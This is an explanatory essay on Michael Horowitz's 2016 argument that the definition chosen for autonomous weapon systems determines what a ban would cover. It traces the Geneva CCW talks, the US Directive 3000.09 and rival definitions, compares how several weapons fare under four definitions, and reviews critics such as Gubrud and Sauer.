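# Horowitz's "Why Words Matter": how defining autonomous weapons shapes their regulation

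## What is Horowitz's essay, and what dispute did it enter?

"Why Words Matter: The Real World Consequences of Defining Autonomous Weapons Systems" is a short essay on arms control by the political scientist Michael C. Horowitz, published in the Spring 2016 issue of the Temple International & Comparative Law Journal. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Governments and campaigners were then arguing over whether to ban such weapons. Horowitz argues that the choice of definition has practical consequences because it determines which weapons a ban or regulation would cover. Near the start, he complains of "a basic lack of agreement over what an autonomous weapon actually is", a line Leys quotes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*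 (2020).

In 2016, Horowitz was an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania and had worked for the US Defense Department, according to the author's note to his other 2016 essay, published in *Daedalus*. That essay sorts autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems. He later returned to the Pentagon and oversaw the office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, a job mentioned in the 2026 ChinaTalk interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

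Horowitz wrote the essay for a one-day workshop held the previous autumn at Temple University's law school and co-sponsored by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Duncan Hollis, the host, explained in the Opinio Juris post *Autonomous Legal Reasoning* that specialists in cyberwar, drones and autonomous weapons tended to talk only among themselves, and that he wanted them in one room with ethicists and political scientists. The journal then printed the participants' short and "often provocative" papers.

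The thirteen papers in the issue disagree on whether autonomous weapons exist. Shane Harris's title includes the words "Killer Robots Are Here. Get Used To It." In *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems-but Not Cyber-Weapons?*, the law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016) calls the weapons "merely hypothetical" and asks why states want a treaty on them at all. He leaves out landmines because a mine reacts but never undertakes to target anything. But he concedes that some missile defences are fully autonomous in practice, since the operator has so little time to override them that the role is "more decorative than real". Much of this disagreement is about words rather than the weapons themselves.

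### The campaign for a ban and the talks in Geneva

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone built them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that Human Rights Watch helped found, took up the demand. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign.

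The campaign's main forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, states use it to prohibit or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its five protocols cover landmines and blinding lasers, among other things, and states can add another without rewriting the rest. Human Rights Watch (2016) asked for a Protocol VI prohibiting autonomous weapons. But the CCW works by consensus. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that a single objecting state can block a decision, so a ban there would need the consent of the militaries most interested in the technology. The campaign's backgrounder, *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, set the goal as a total ban "regardless of the forum" and suggested that like-minded states negotiate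 separately if the CCW failed.

The UN Human Rights Council took up the subject in May 2013, and that November CCW states agreed by consensus to discuss what they called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) called this consensus a rare feat in disarmament diplomacy. Three informal meetings of experts followed, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. A French ambassador chaired the first and a German ambassador the other two, according to the *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Campaign, in its 2016 report on the third meeting, counted 87 states at the first, 90 at the second and 94 at the third.

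The informal meetings had modest results. The 2014 meeting ended with no formal outcome, only a four-page summary by the chair (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014). The mandate for 2016 was nearly the same, except that the experts could agree on recommendations by consensus. The campaign welcomed even this small change, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*. The experts agreed on one recommendation, to replace the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which states set up that December. By the end of the April meeting, 14 states supported a ban, according to UNA-UK, a British member of the campaign.

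The journal dated its contents page April 10, 2016, the day before that third meeting opened. Two attendees wrote in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that the open issues, including definitions, human control and accountability, were the same ones an observer had listed after the first meeting two years earlier.

Supporters of a ban had a political explanation for the delay. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, argued in its *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 3* that definitions "are about politics and power". It complained that some states seemed to want to "define away" autonomous weapons by describing the category as something that might never exist while pursuing technology that fitted it. If that is right, a call to settle the definition first can delay a ban, whatever the motive behind it. That suspicion is relevant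 to Horowitz's essay, though nothing in the record suggests that delay was his aim.

### The American definition of 2012

The United States had already defined autonomous weapons in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it on November 21, 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first such policy announcement by any country.

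The directive's drafters distinguished three classes of weapon by who selects the target. They used "target selection" to mean deciding that the weapon should attack one particular target or one particular group of targets. The examples below come from Scharre and Horowitz (2015), *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Israel's Harpy is one. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target and destroys itself in striking it. The Harpy looks for enemy radars, and the people who launch it do not know which radar it will hit.
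- A human-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can intervene and stop it. The US Navy's Aegis air defence system has a mode of this kind for shooting down incoming missiles. In the directive this is a subset of the first class.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. A pilot who fires a homing missile at an enemy aircraft has chosen the aircraft, and the missile steers itself there.

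The class determined what the US military could do with a weapon by default. Semi-autonomous weapons could use lethal force. Human-supervised ones could defend crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, but could not select people as targets. Other autonomous weapons could apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, and only against equipment. Anything outside these limits needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch called the result a moratorium with waivers. The definition already had a practical effect inside one government, because the developer of a lethal weapon that searched for its own targets faced a senior review that the developer of an ordinary homing missile did not.

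The boundary between those two is less clear than the list suggests. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch. They leave the aircraft with no particular target in memory, fly to a point in space, switch on their seekers and attack whatever fits their target criteria. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics and procedures meant to ensure, as far as possible, that the only things in the seeker's view are the targets the operator chose. Classification therefore depends partly on how people use a weapon, so an inspector could not determine it from the hardware alone.

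Mark Gubrud, a supporter of a ban, criticized this part of the policy in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Gubrud (2015) asked what selecting a target consists of, whether an operator may specify a target by type, location or behaviour, and how a weapon chooses when it finds a group and can attack only one member. Gubrud's larger worry was that nearly all of the technological frontier lay in systems that could pass as semi-autonomous. This objection is serious because, if it is correct, the Pentagon had put its strictest controls on the class of weapons with the least development under way.

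### Scharre and Horowitz on the word "autonomy"

Paul Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive (Scharre, 2023). By 2014 he was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Horowitz was an adjunct fellow, and the two were writing together about the terms used in the debate.

The complaint started soon after the first Geneva meeting. That July, a commentary from CNAS (2014) described confusion over what the participants had been discussing, since "autonomous robot" might call to mind a household vacuum cleaner or the Terminator. In November, Scharre and Horowitz (2014) asked in a *Politico* article, *Do Killer Robots Save Lives?*, whether homing torpedoes, in service since the Second World War, were "killer robots" too. They accused some activists of blurring the line between science-fiction robots and precision-guided weapons, which they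 believed had greatly reduced civilian casualties. In a briefing for delegates that month, *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) urged states to renew the mandate for the talks and to clarify their terms.

Scharre and Horowitz made this argument most fully in their working paper of February 2015. They warned that some people wanted to regulate or ban autonomous weapons "even before consensus exists on how to define the category", and called the lack of clear terms a recipe for disaster. They worried that a loosely worded rule would outlaw far more than its sponsors intended. Their example was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's minimum standards for "meaningful human control", a proposed measure of how much control people must keep over the use of force. They argued that those standards, applied strictly, would forbid whole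 classes of weapons going back to the catapult. In CNAS's *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are* (2015), Scharre told a reporter that campaigners wanted to ban killer robots, "but nobody is sure what that is".

Much of the confusion, on their account, comes from using one word for at least three different things.

Autonomy can refer to the relationship between a machine and the person in charge of it, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. If the machine stops and waits for human input, the human is "in the loop". If it runs by itself while someone watches and can intervene, the human is "on the loop". If nobody can intervene, the human is "out of the loop".

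People also use "autonomous" to describe how complex a machine is. On this scale, a tripwire is automatic, a programmable thermostat is automated, and "autonomous" is sometimes reserved for machines that learn or direct themselves and whose behaviour nobody can predict directly from the code. Scharre and Horowitz found no clear boundaries between these levels.

The machine's task also matters. A landmine and a toaster both work by simple mechanical switches, and both leave the human out of the loop once activated, but the landmine is dangerous because of the job it does. Calling a machine autonomous is meaningless, they concluded, until one specifies which function it performs on its own.

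These three dimensions vary independently. A missile can have a much more sophisticated seeker and still go only where a person has sent it, while a crude device can search for targets on its own. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate this best with two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of about 90 kilometres and stays in the air for roughly four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless the crew fires it at a radar they already know about. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can fly for more than two and a half hours and search as it goes. A loitering munition need not have a more sophisticated sensor than a homing missile, because the extra time and area take the choice of target away from the operator.

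The distinction also helps in judging whether their criticism of the campaign was fair. They wrote that activists had yet to offer a clear definition or say precisely what they wanted banned. But Human Rights Watch had done much of this in its 2013 review. It matched the directive's three classes to weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop, and proposed banning out-of-the-loop weapons and any with only nominal human supervision. It exempted defensive systems such as the US Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. Scharre and Horowitz list Human Rights Watch among the bodies whose definitions essentially match the common-sense one, so the claim that "nobody is sure" is overstated.

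They still had a point, because Human Rights Watch used two different tests. Its main definition is based on human control, but it justified the exemption for defensive systems by their lack of complexity, calling them "automatic" rather than "autonomous" because they run a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. A defensive gun whose operator has a second or two to object could be banned under one test but not the other.

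Scharre and Horowitz's own proposal keeps the focus on human control and the single task of choosing targets. They defined an autonomous weapon system as one meant, after activation, to choose and attack targets in cases where "a human has not decided" on those specific targets. This definition is based on what a person has decided, whereas the directive's was based on what a weapon can do without further intervention. They made the change because some critics had argued that a homing missile's seeker "selects" its target, which would mean that autonomous weapons had existed for some seventy years and the debate was needless. They also suggested dropping the word "autonomy" in favor of "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" weapons.

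The proposal rests on an assumption that a supporter of a ban need not accept. Scharre and Horowitz assumed that autonomous weapons, however defined, generally do not exist yet, and inferred that any definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. This seems a reasonable guide to what people feared in 2015, but it is not neutral. By their own count, at least 30 countries were using or developing human-supervised defensive systems. All of these are autonomous weapons under the directive, and Scharre and Horowitz have to treat them as a "notable exception". Someone who thought that militaries had already given machines too much control would see no reason to start with a definition that excludes existing weapons.

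## How does the essay say a definition decides what gets regulated?

Horowitz starts from the lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, which he treats, in the sentence Leys quotes from the essay's second page, as an obstacle to understanding the ethical, legal and strategic questions they raise. Two people who disagree about a ban may be thinking of different machines.

Horowitz also thought that definitions matter politically. In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, Wyatt, who studies autonomous weapons at the University of New South Wales, cites the essay's opening page for the "regulatory and discursive power of definitions". Wyatt infers that states have a strategic incentive to keep their definitions distinct.

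If states agreed to ban autonomous weapons, they would have to define the term, and their definition would determine which weapons the ban covered. A broad definition would include weapons that armed forces have used for generations, such as the homing munitions that Horowitz mentions in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), the companion essay in *Daedalus*. Some proposals are broader still, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro's, which covers any automated system that can start using lethal force without a specific and deliberate human decision. In the law review article *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) objects that definitions this broad put the crudest landmine in the same class as the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

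A narrow definition can make a ban cover too little. If "autonomous" requires something like a human mind, the ban covers only machines that nobody is building, and a government can sign it without cancelling any programmes. So a delegate who chooses a definition is partly choosing a policy, even if the choice seems to be only about wording.

### Munitions, platforms and battle plans

In 2016, Horowitz sorted autonomous weapons into three levels, according to how much of a military operation the machine takes over, rather than trying to settle the definition. Wyatt cites "Why Words Matter" for these levels, and Horowitz discusses them at length in *Daedalus*.

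The lowest level is the munition, such as a missile or torpedo. Horowitz sees little new here. Somebody still launches the weapon after judging that a target, or a set of targets, justifies force, and existing accountability rules could probably extend to that person. He concedes that the Harpy will destroy a radar whether it is on a school roof or a military base. But the Harpy runs no complicated algorithm that would make it unpredictable, so whoever launches it is responsible for making sure the radar is a lawful target. In a footnote, he adds that autonomous munitions may not be autonomous weapons at all, depending on the definition.

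A platform is a ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries munitions, and an autonomous one would decide what to fire them at. How far people can control it depends on where it operates. Horowitz thinks a platform confined to a clear war zone may cause no special difficulty. A drone that patrols in search of insurgents has to distinguish them from civilians by itself, and it can fail in more ways as it does more of that work.

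Accountability also becomes harder, because the person who activates a platform may not understand how it will carry out the mission. Horowitz imagines a robot soldier that clears a building and kills the civilians inside. The programmer may never have thought of that situation, and the commander may have been unable to predict it. One remedy is to hold the commander responsible, as armies do when soldiers commit war crimes, though Horowitz admits this is arguably unfair if the machine malfunctioned. He also notes that today's weapons can raise the same problem, as in 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft and nobody was held personally accountable.

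The top level is a system that would replace commanders and their staffs. It would estimate the chance of winning, decide whether to attack, draw up the plan and direct people or robots to carry it out. Horowitz knew of no such system, even in research, but it worries him most. Its plans could follow logically from its programming yet be unpredictable to the people executing them, who might stop feeling responsible for the casualties.

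Under this ordering, the system that raises the most serious concern may fall outside a definition of autonomous weapons based on selecting and engaging targets. A planning system might hand its plan to human soldiers, who would then choose the targets and fire. Horowitz partly acknowledges this problem.

The levels also make a poor legal boundary. Wyatt, citing the essay, recommends defining autonomy at the level of the platform and excluding both disposable munitions and planning systems. His working definition covers a "weapon delivery platform" that analyses its environment and decides for itself whether to fire. This excludes the Harpy, a loitering munition, although Scharre and Horowitz had written in 2015 that loitering munitions that search a wide area were the most likely autonomous weapons in the near term. In *Daedalus*, Horowitz acknowledges that a cruise missile able to loiter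 for days while looking for particular people would raise new questions. Such a missile would still be a munition, and would differ from the Harpy in how far and how long it could search and in what it searched for.

### Six weapons under four definitions

The essay's claim is easier to judge when real definitions are applied to real weapons. Four definitions were available when Horowitz wrote. One of them, the American definition of 2012, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

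Britain's Ministry of Defence had defined autonomy much more strictly in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, which Crootof quotes. An autonomous system had to understand "higher level intent and direction" and grasp its situation as well as a person could. A machine that only followed rules, however complex, counted as "automated".

The Red Cross chose much broader wording. Its 2015 definition, as Wyatt quotes it, covers any weapon system with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The definition explains "select" in parentheses as "search for or detect, identify, track, select".

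Horowitz's essay quotes a definition that Crootof, then a doctoral candidate in law at Yale, wrote for the law of armed conflict. It covers a weapon that draws conclusions from information it has gathered, within limits set by its programming, and "is capable of independently selecting and engaging targets". This excludes an ordinary landmine, which draws no conclusions and only reacts to pressure, but would include a mine that used an algorithm to tell a child from a tank. Because the weapon only has to be "capable" of choosing its own targets, a gun that can do so is autonomous even when its crew makes every decision.

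Crootof uses a robot vacuum cleaner to explain target selection. The owner can pick a dirty spot for the robot to clean, or pick a room and let the robot work out where to go. She compares the first mode to a semi-autonomous weapon sent against a particular target, and the second to an autonomous weapon sent to find targets of a certain kind.

The six weapons run from the 1940s to the imaginary:

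- The German Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two hydrophones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submariners launched it at a ship they had already found.
- The AMRAAM is an American air-to-air missile. A pilot launches it, usually at an aircraft too far away to see, and it finds the target with its own radar.
- The Harpy searches a wide area for enemy radars.
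- The Phalanx is a ship's gun for shooting down missiles. Its crew can switch it to an automatic mode when too many arrive at once, and can override it.
- The autonomous Reaper is Horowitz's invention, a version of the American drone with software that lets it hunt and fire by itself. Assume that its commander has told it to look for a type of target, such as insurgents.
- The battle-planning system is the one at Horowitz's highest level.

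| Weapon | US 2012 | UK 2011 | Red Cross 2015 | Crootof 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren homing torpedo | No | No | Debatable | Debatable |
| AMRAAM missile | No | No | Debatable | Debatable |
| Harpy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous Reaper (hypothetical) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Battle-planning system (hypothetical) | Debatable | Debatable | Debatable | Debatable |
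| **Clearly covered** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Covered on the widest reading** | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Some of these answers come directly from the sources. The American directive explicitly classes homing munitions as semi-autonomous, and Crootof lists the Phalanx as autonomous. The other answers are inferences from the wording, and a government lawyer could contest them.

The torpedo and the AMRAAM are debatable because a person has chosen the ship or aircraft, but the weapon detects, tracks and attacks whatever it finds. Under the Red Cross wording, their classification depends on whether detecting and tracking count as selecting. Crootof treats a missile as semi-autonomous if it pursues a specific target that a person picked in advance, but she finds weapons that lock on after launch "more problematic". The Wren might not even qualify as semi-autonomous under her definition, since steering towards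 a noise is close to a simple reaction.

Whether the battle-planning system is an autonomous weapon is debatable under every definition, because it may direct robots, soldiers or both. But it comes closest to meeting the British definition, which required a system to understand intent and choose between courses of action. The Reaper does not meet that definition if its software follows rules, although Horowitz considers a hunter-killer drone that chooses targets by algorithm clearly an autonomous weapon.

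Three of the four definitions clearly cover the same three weapons, which is more agreement than you would expect from the complaints about terminology. The serious differences are the British requirement of human-like understanding and the status of homing weapons, but these matter a great deal to what a ban would do.

A ban that used the American definition would outlaw the Harpy and the Phalanx's automatic mode but not homing missiles. Scharre and Horowitz counted 25 navies with the Phalanx, and these would presumably insist on an exemption.

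A ban using Britain's definition of autonomous weapons would not have covered any weapon in anyone's arsenal. Because of that definition, Crootof thought Britain's declared policy of not using autonomous weapons had "minimal practical impact."

On its widest reading, the Red Cross definition would extend a ban to most missiles with a seeker. If Scharre and Horowitz are right that precision weapons spare civilians, such a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But it is not clear that the definition should be read as a proposal for what to ban, because the Red Cross offered an earlier version to open a discussion, "for the purposes of the meeting" it held with experts in 2014.

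Crootof used her definition to argue against a total ban. She reasoned that if autonomous weapons already exist and militaries use them lawfully, the class cannot be inherently unlawful, and that states are unlikely to give up weapons that work. She wanted a treaty to regulate them instead. Scharre and Horowitz had thought a definition was bad if it implied that autonomous weapons already exist, but Crootof treated that implication as a discovery. This is good evidence for Horowitz's thesis, because a choice of words moved the argument from preventing future weapons to governing present ones.

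Definitions could also change how militaries build weapons. Israel's Iron Dome and the American C-RAM, which shoot down rockets, identify a threat but need an operator's approval to fire, and the operator has only seconds to respond. If any human approval is enough, these systems are semi-autonomous, while a gun that fires unless its operator vetoes it is autonomous. Crootof expected that militaries hoping to avoid restrictions might favour designs that require approval. She saw some benefit in this because it would clarify who was accountable for each engagement, but she doubted that approval given in seconds was a real decision. Her test therefore treats a weapon as effectively autonomous unless the operator has time to evaluate the target, its military importance and the likely incidental harm. Under this test, Iron Dome would fall into the regulated class without any change to its hardware.

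### What counts as selecting a target?

The verb "select" causes most of the trouble with homing weapons. In *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, Conn (2016) quotes Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, who asks of the American definition, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?"

After the Red Cross asked for better data on the weapons states were using, Roff compiled a database of 284 weapon systems from Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. She coded each for about 20 capabilities and grouped these into indices for moving without help, identifying targets, and setting goals and plans. Most "smart" weapons scored well on movement and target identification, but few if any could set their own goals. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore cover much of the modern arsenal if "selecting" a target means detecting it, but almost none if it means deciding what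 to aim for in the first place.

The Pentagon's drafters had a partial answer. The directive treats selection as the decision that a particular target should be attacked, so a torpedo that detects a ship has not selected it if the captain has already decided to sink that ship. This separates the two verbs, but the directive does not specify how precisely the captain must have identified the ship. Gubrud thought this omission made the semi-autonomous class a loophole.

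His main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was entering production in 2015. A video from its manufacturer shows the missile avoiding unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet and picking out one ship among several, all without contact with a human decision-maker. The Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous, so it did not have to go through the senior review. Gubrud had called the rule "a loophole The Terminator could walk through" in an earlier post that Crootof quotes.

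Horowitz imagines a commander sending a Reaper drone to look for insurgents, which makes it autonomous under the American definition. If the commander instead sends it across the world to find and kill one named man, it arguably becomes semi-autonomous because a human has selected an individual target, even though recognising one man in a crowd may well be the harder task for the machine.

Scharre and Horowitz reply, as they did for the HARM missile, that a homing weapon is useless unless its operator already knows of a target. This argument is convincing for the Wren, which had little chance of finding any ship except the one its crew had aimed at. It is much less convincing for a missile that can search for a fleet, and it does not help with the drone.

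For those weapons, a defender of the American definition has to appeal to how militaries use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on deployment policies as well as technical capacity. That seems right as an account of how a careful military behaves, but in a treaty it would leave each state relying on rivals' procedures that it cannot see. To reduce that problem, Gubrud suggested keeping an encrypted record of each decision to attack and the data behind it, which could later be used to verify that a human had been in control.

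Gubrud uses a simpler definition, under which any system that operates without further human intervention is autonomous, whether or not it is doing what its operator wanted. This makes the Wren an autonomous weapon, the result that Scharre and Horowitz had rewritten their definition to avoid. Gubrud accepted it because his concern was with future weapons. Under his approach, a treaty could begin with the broad definition and then list the classes of weapon that it does not ban. It could leave landmines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates to other treaties, and allow automated defences against incoming munitions under human supervision and with limits on their range. It would ban hunter-killer weapons outright, including the anti-ship missile, which he placed in that class.

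If states could adopt a broad definition and exempt particular weapons, the definition would not commit them to a broad ban. Horowitz's thesis would then need a qualification, because the list of exemptions would decide what gets regulated at least as much as the definition would. Horowitz could fairly respond that negotiators would have the same argument over the list. To decide whether the AMRAAM belongs on it, they would have to agree on what is different about a weapon that chooses its own targets, which the definition was supposed to establish. But they would be arguing about particular classes of weapon, with known ranges and seekers, and that may be easier to settle than the meaning of "select". Gubrud expected bargaining in any case, and thought that drawing a line mattered more than where states drew it.

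## How was the essay received, and what are the objections to it?

Gubrud's plan, a broad definition with a negotiated list of exemptions, was one way to handle the problem Horowitz had described. Over the next ten years, other writers suggested different ways, and some denied that definitions were the obstacle. Much of the work relevant to the essay is not about it. Leys and Wyatt cite it, but they use its ideas without testing them.

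Leys cites the essay once, in a footnote to an article about self-defence in international crises. The footnote lists several definitions, cites Horowitz on the lack of agreement, and notes a common theme, that the weapon selects and engages targets independently. Leys then works with that theme for some thirty pages. The disagreement Horowitz complained of did little to delay this legal analysis, partly because its main example, the Harpy, clearly fits the American, Red Cross and Crootof definitions.

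Wyatt makes more use of the essay, citing it in five notes. One cites it only as the source for Crootof's definition, which Horowitz quotes, and another uses it to support defining autonomy at the level of the platform. Most interestingly, Wyatt twice cites Horowitz for the claim that definitions have power, and sees an example in China's endorsement of a ban on LAWS in April 2018. Campaigners first took this as a victory, but China's definition covered only weapons that met several conditions, including that nobody could stop them once activated, so the ban would not cover the Phalanx.

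Wyatt concludes that without an agreed definition any international regulation would be "vulnerable from its inception", and warns that autonomous weapons could end up like terrorism, which still has no universal definition. The comparison is less discouraging than Wyatt intends, because states did conclude treaties against hijacking aircraft, taking hostages and bombing public places. Perhaps they could also regulate particular things autonomous weapons do without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

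### Do arguments about definitions serve delay?

On April 12, 2016, the second day of the third Geneva meeting, delegates discussed definitions. One panel was titled "Towards a Working Definition of LAWS" (Suchman, 2016, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*). Wendell Wallach, of Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, complained that some delegations seemed to be making the matter more complicated than it was.

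Acheson (2016), writing for Reaching Critical Will, reported the complaint in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, along with the charge that some states seemed to want to "define away" the weapons. Acheson wrote that many of the delegations that called clear definitions necessary for progress were themselves avoiding practical ones. Acheson thought three years of talks and studies had already produced "a very clear picture" of the weapons at issue.

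Richard Moyes offered the meeting a definition in one line: "weapon systems with elements of autonomy operating without meaningful human control". Moyes spoke for Article 36, a campaign group that takes its name from the treaty clause requiring states to review new weapons. He listed four things that meaningful control requires:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the technology, the intended outcome and the context
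- timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene
- accountability

Article 36 conceded that this list doesn't immediately show how much control is enough. Moyes's definition is therefore short partly because it leaves open the hard question of how much control counts as "meaningful".

The complaint about delay is compatible with Horowitz's main claim, and in one respect depends on it. A state can "define away" its weapons by proposing a futuristic definition only if the definition decides what a treaty covers.

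The complaint does count against the sequence Scharre and Horowitz seemed to want in 2015, when they objected to regulating autonomous weapons before there was any consensus on what they are. Switzerland suggested a sensible alternative. In 2016 it described LAWS broadly, as weapons that partly or fully replace a human in tasks governed by the laws of war, and said it was too early to separate acceptable from unacceptable systems. The next year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*, it added that regulation might require a narrower definition, but that one wasn't yet needed for discussion. On this approach states can talk using a loose description and argue over exact wording when they draft a rule, though they may never start drafting.

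It is hard to prove that anyone was stalling, because a delegate who fears an overbroad ban and a delegate who wants no treaty will both ask for a precise definition. A fairer test is whether a government's own proposal covers any weapon that could be built. The British definition of 2011 fails that test, whatever its drafters intended, because it requires human-like understanding.

### Rules for functions instead of weapons

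In *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs*, Chris Jenks, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, starts from a complaint that Horowitz could have made. Jenks argues that the real concern about LAWS is that they select and engage targets without human intervention, but that militaries have used weapons that do this since 1980, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots could not specify which of them its ban should include. This criticism is a little harsh, since Human Rights Watch had exempted the Phalanx and Iron Dome in 2013.

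Jenks drew a different lesson than Horowitz did. In another paper, which Wyatt summarises, Jenks called full autonomy a distraction and urged CCW states to discuss critical functions, the Red Cross's term for selecting and attacking targets. He regards autonomy as a capability of people and machines working together, so he sees little sense in looking for a fully autonomous machine. He did not expect this change of subject to end the deadlock in the talks.

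The fullest case against defining the weapons is Frank Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), which first appeared in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Sauer is a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the campaign. He calls it a misunderstanding to blame the lack of progress on the lack of a shared definition, and writes that the attempt to define LAWS was "misconceived from the very beginning".

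Sauer argues that autonomy does not suit the way arms control used to work, when negotiators defined a class of hardware, such as a type of missile or tank, then counted it and capped the number. Almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions, and nobody can tell by looking at one how much it depends on human input. A weapon's components may also be in several places and connected by a network, so it may be unclear where the weapon begins and ends.

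Sauer proposes looking at the steps of an attack instead. A person or machine must find a target, fix its position, track it, select it, engage it and assess the result. Machines already do some of these steps without causing much concern, as when a drone flies itself between waypoints. The dispute is mainly about selecting and engaging targets, and Sauer wants states to agree on when a person must do those steps.

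What counts as human control would vary with the setting. A frigate's defences might fire automatically at incoming missiles for short periods on the open sea and still be under human control, because people designed and used them within those limits. A tank's AI-assisted gun in a city would need a person who understood the situation well to trigger every shell.

Sauer also offers a rival explanation for the deadlock, that autonomy is too useful to give up. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon that states could give up with little loss, and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other things. Autonomy could allow faster reactions, swarms of drones under one operator, and weapons that keep working when the enemy jams their communications. Russia, China and the United States were all pursuing it while older arms control treaties were collapsing.

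This is the most serious challenge to the view that definitions come first, although Sauer does not cite Horowitz's work when he discusses definitions. It contradicts the claim that a better definition would unblock the talks, but not the narrower claim that a definition determines what a rule covers, which can be true even if the great powers would reject every proposed rule.

It is also doubtful that the functional approach can do without a definition. Sauer himself uses a fairly broad one when he classes the Harpy as an autonomous weapon because it completes the whole targeting cycle without human intervention, and he gives the Phalanx and the Patriot as further examples. He then has to separate acceptable uses from the rest, mostly by target, treating incoming munitions as a worthwhile use and suggesting that nearly everything else needs more human involvement. Five years earlier, in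 *Stopping Killer Robots*, he had tied a similar exemption to the definition, as Horowitz does, writing that it could be reasonable to spare defensive systems "depending on how the CCW ends up defining autonomous weapons systems". *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, also favours a focus on critical functions, but its title implies that regulation depends on a definition, contrary to Sauer's view.

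Part of Sauer's objection still holds after this reply. A treaty that required a person to approve every shot at a human being would bind tank crews, armed drone operators and the guards behind an automatic border gun, and nobody would have to decide which of these weapons is autonomous. But states would still have to define approval, and Crootof had already doubted that a decision made in seconds is a real one. Horowitz's point about words would then apply to "approval" or "control" rather than to the name of the weapon.

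Supporters of "meaningful human control" have run into this problem. Heather Roff, who worked on the concept with Moyes from 2014, recalls in a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that their joint paper for the April 2016 meeting argued for greater clarity about it. She has also called it a "political concept", meant to bring states into talks. An ambiguous phrase is useful for that purpose, but it would be much less useful to an officer working out whether an attack is legal.

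### Can anyone write a better definition?

Other scholars accept that definitions matter but criticise the way governments write them. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared twelve official definitions from ten states, the Red Cross and NATO. Four features recurred (autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the weapon's purpose), but governments treated them differently. Only France and China mentioned learning. The Netherlands counted a weapon as autonomous only if nobody could stop the attack after launch, while the United States included weapons that an operator can override. France said that lethal autonomous weapons systems "do not currently exist", and Israel objected to describing them as "deciding" anything.

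Taddeo and Blanchard, like Crootof, thought that the British definition would constrain Britain very little. They noted that thirty states had reportedly endorsed a ban by August 2020, but doubted that anyone could enforce one without a shared idea of what it covered. That doubt is very close to Horowitz's thesis, though they don't cite him.

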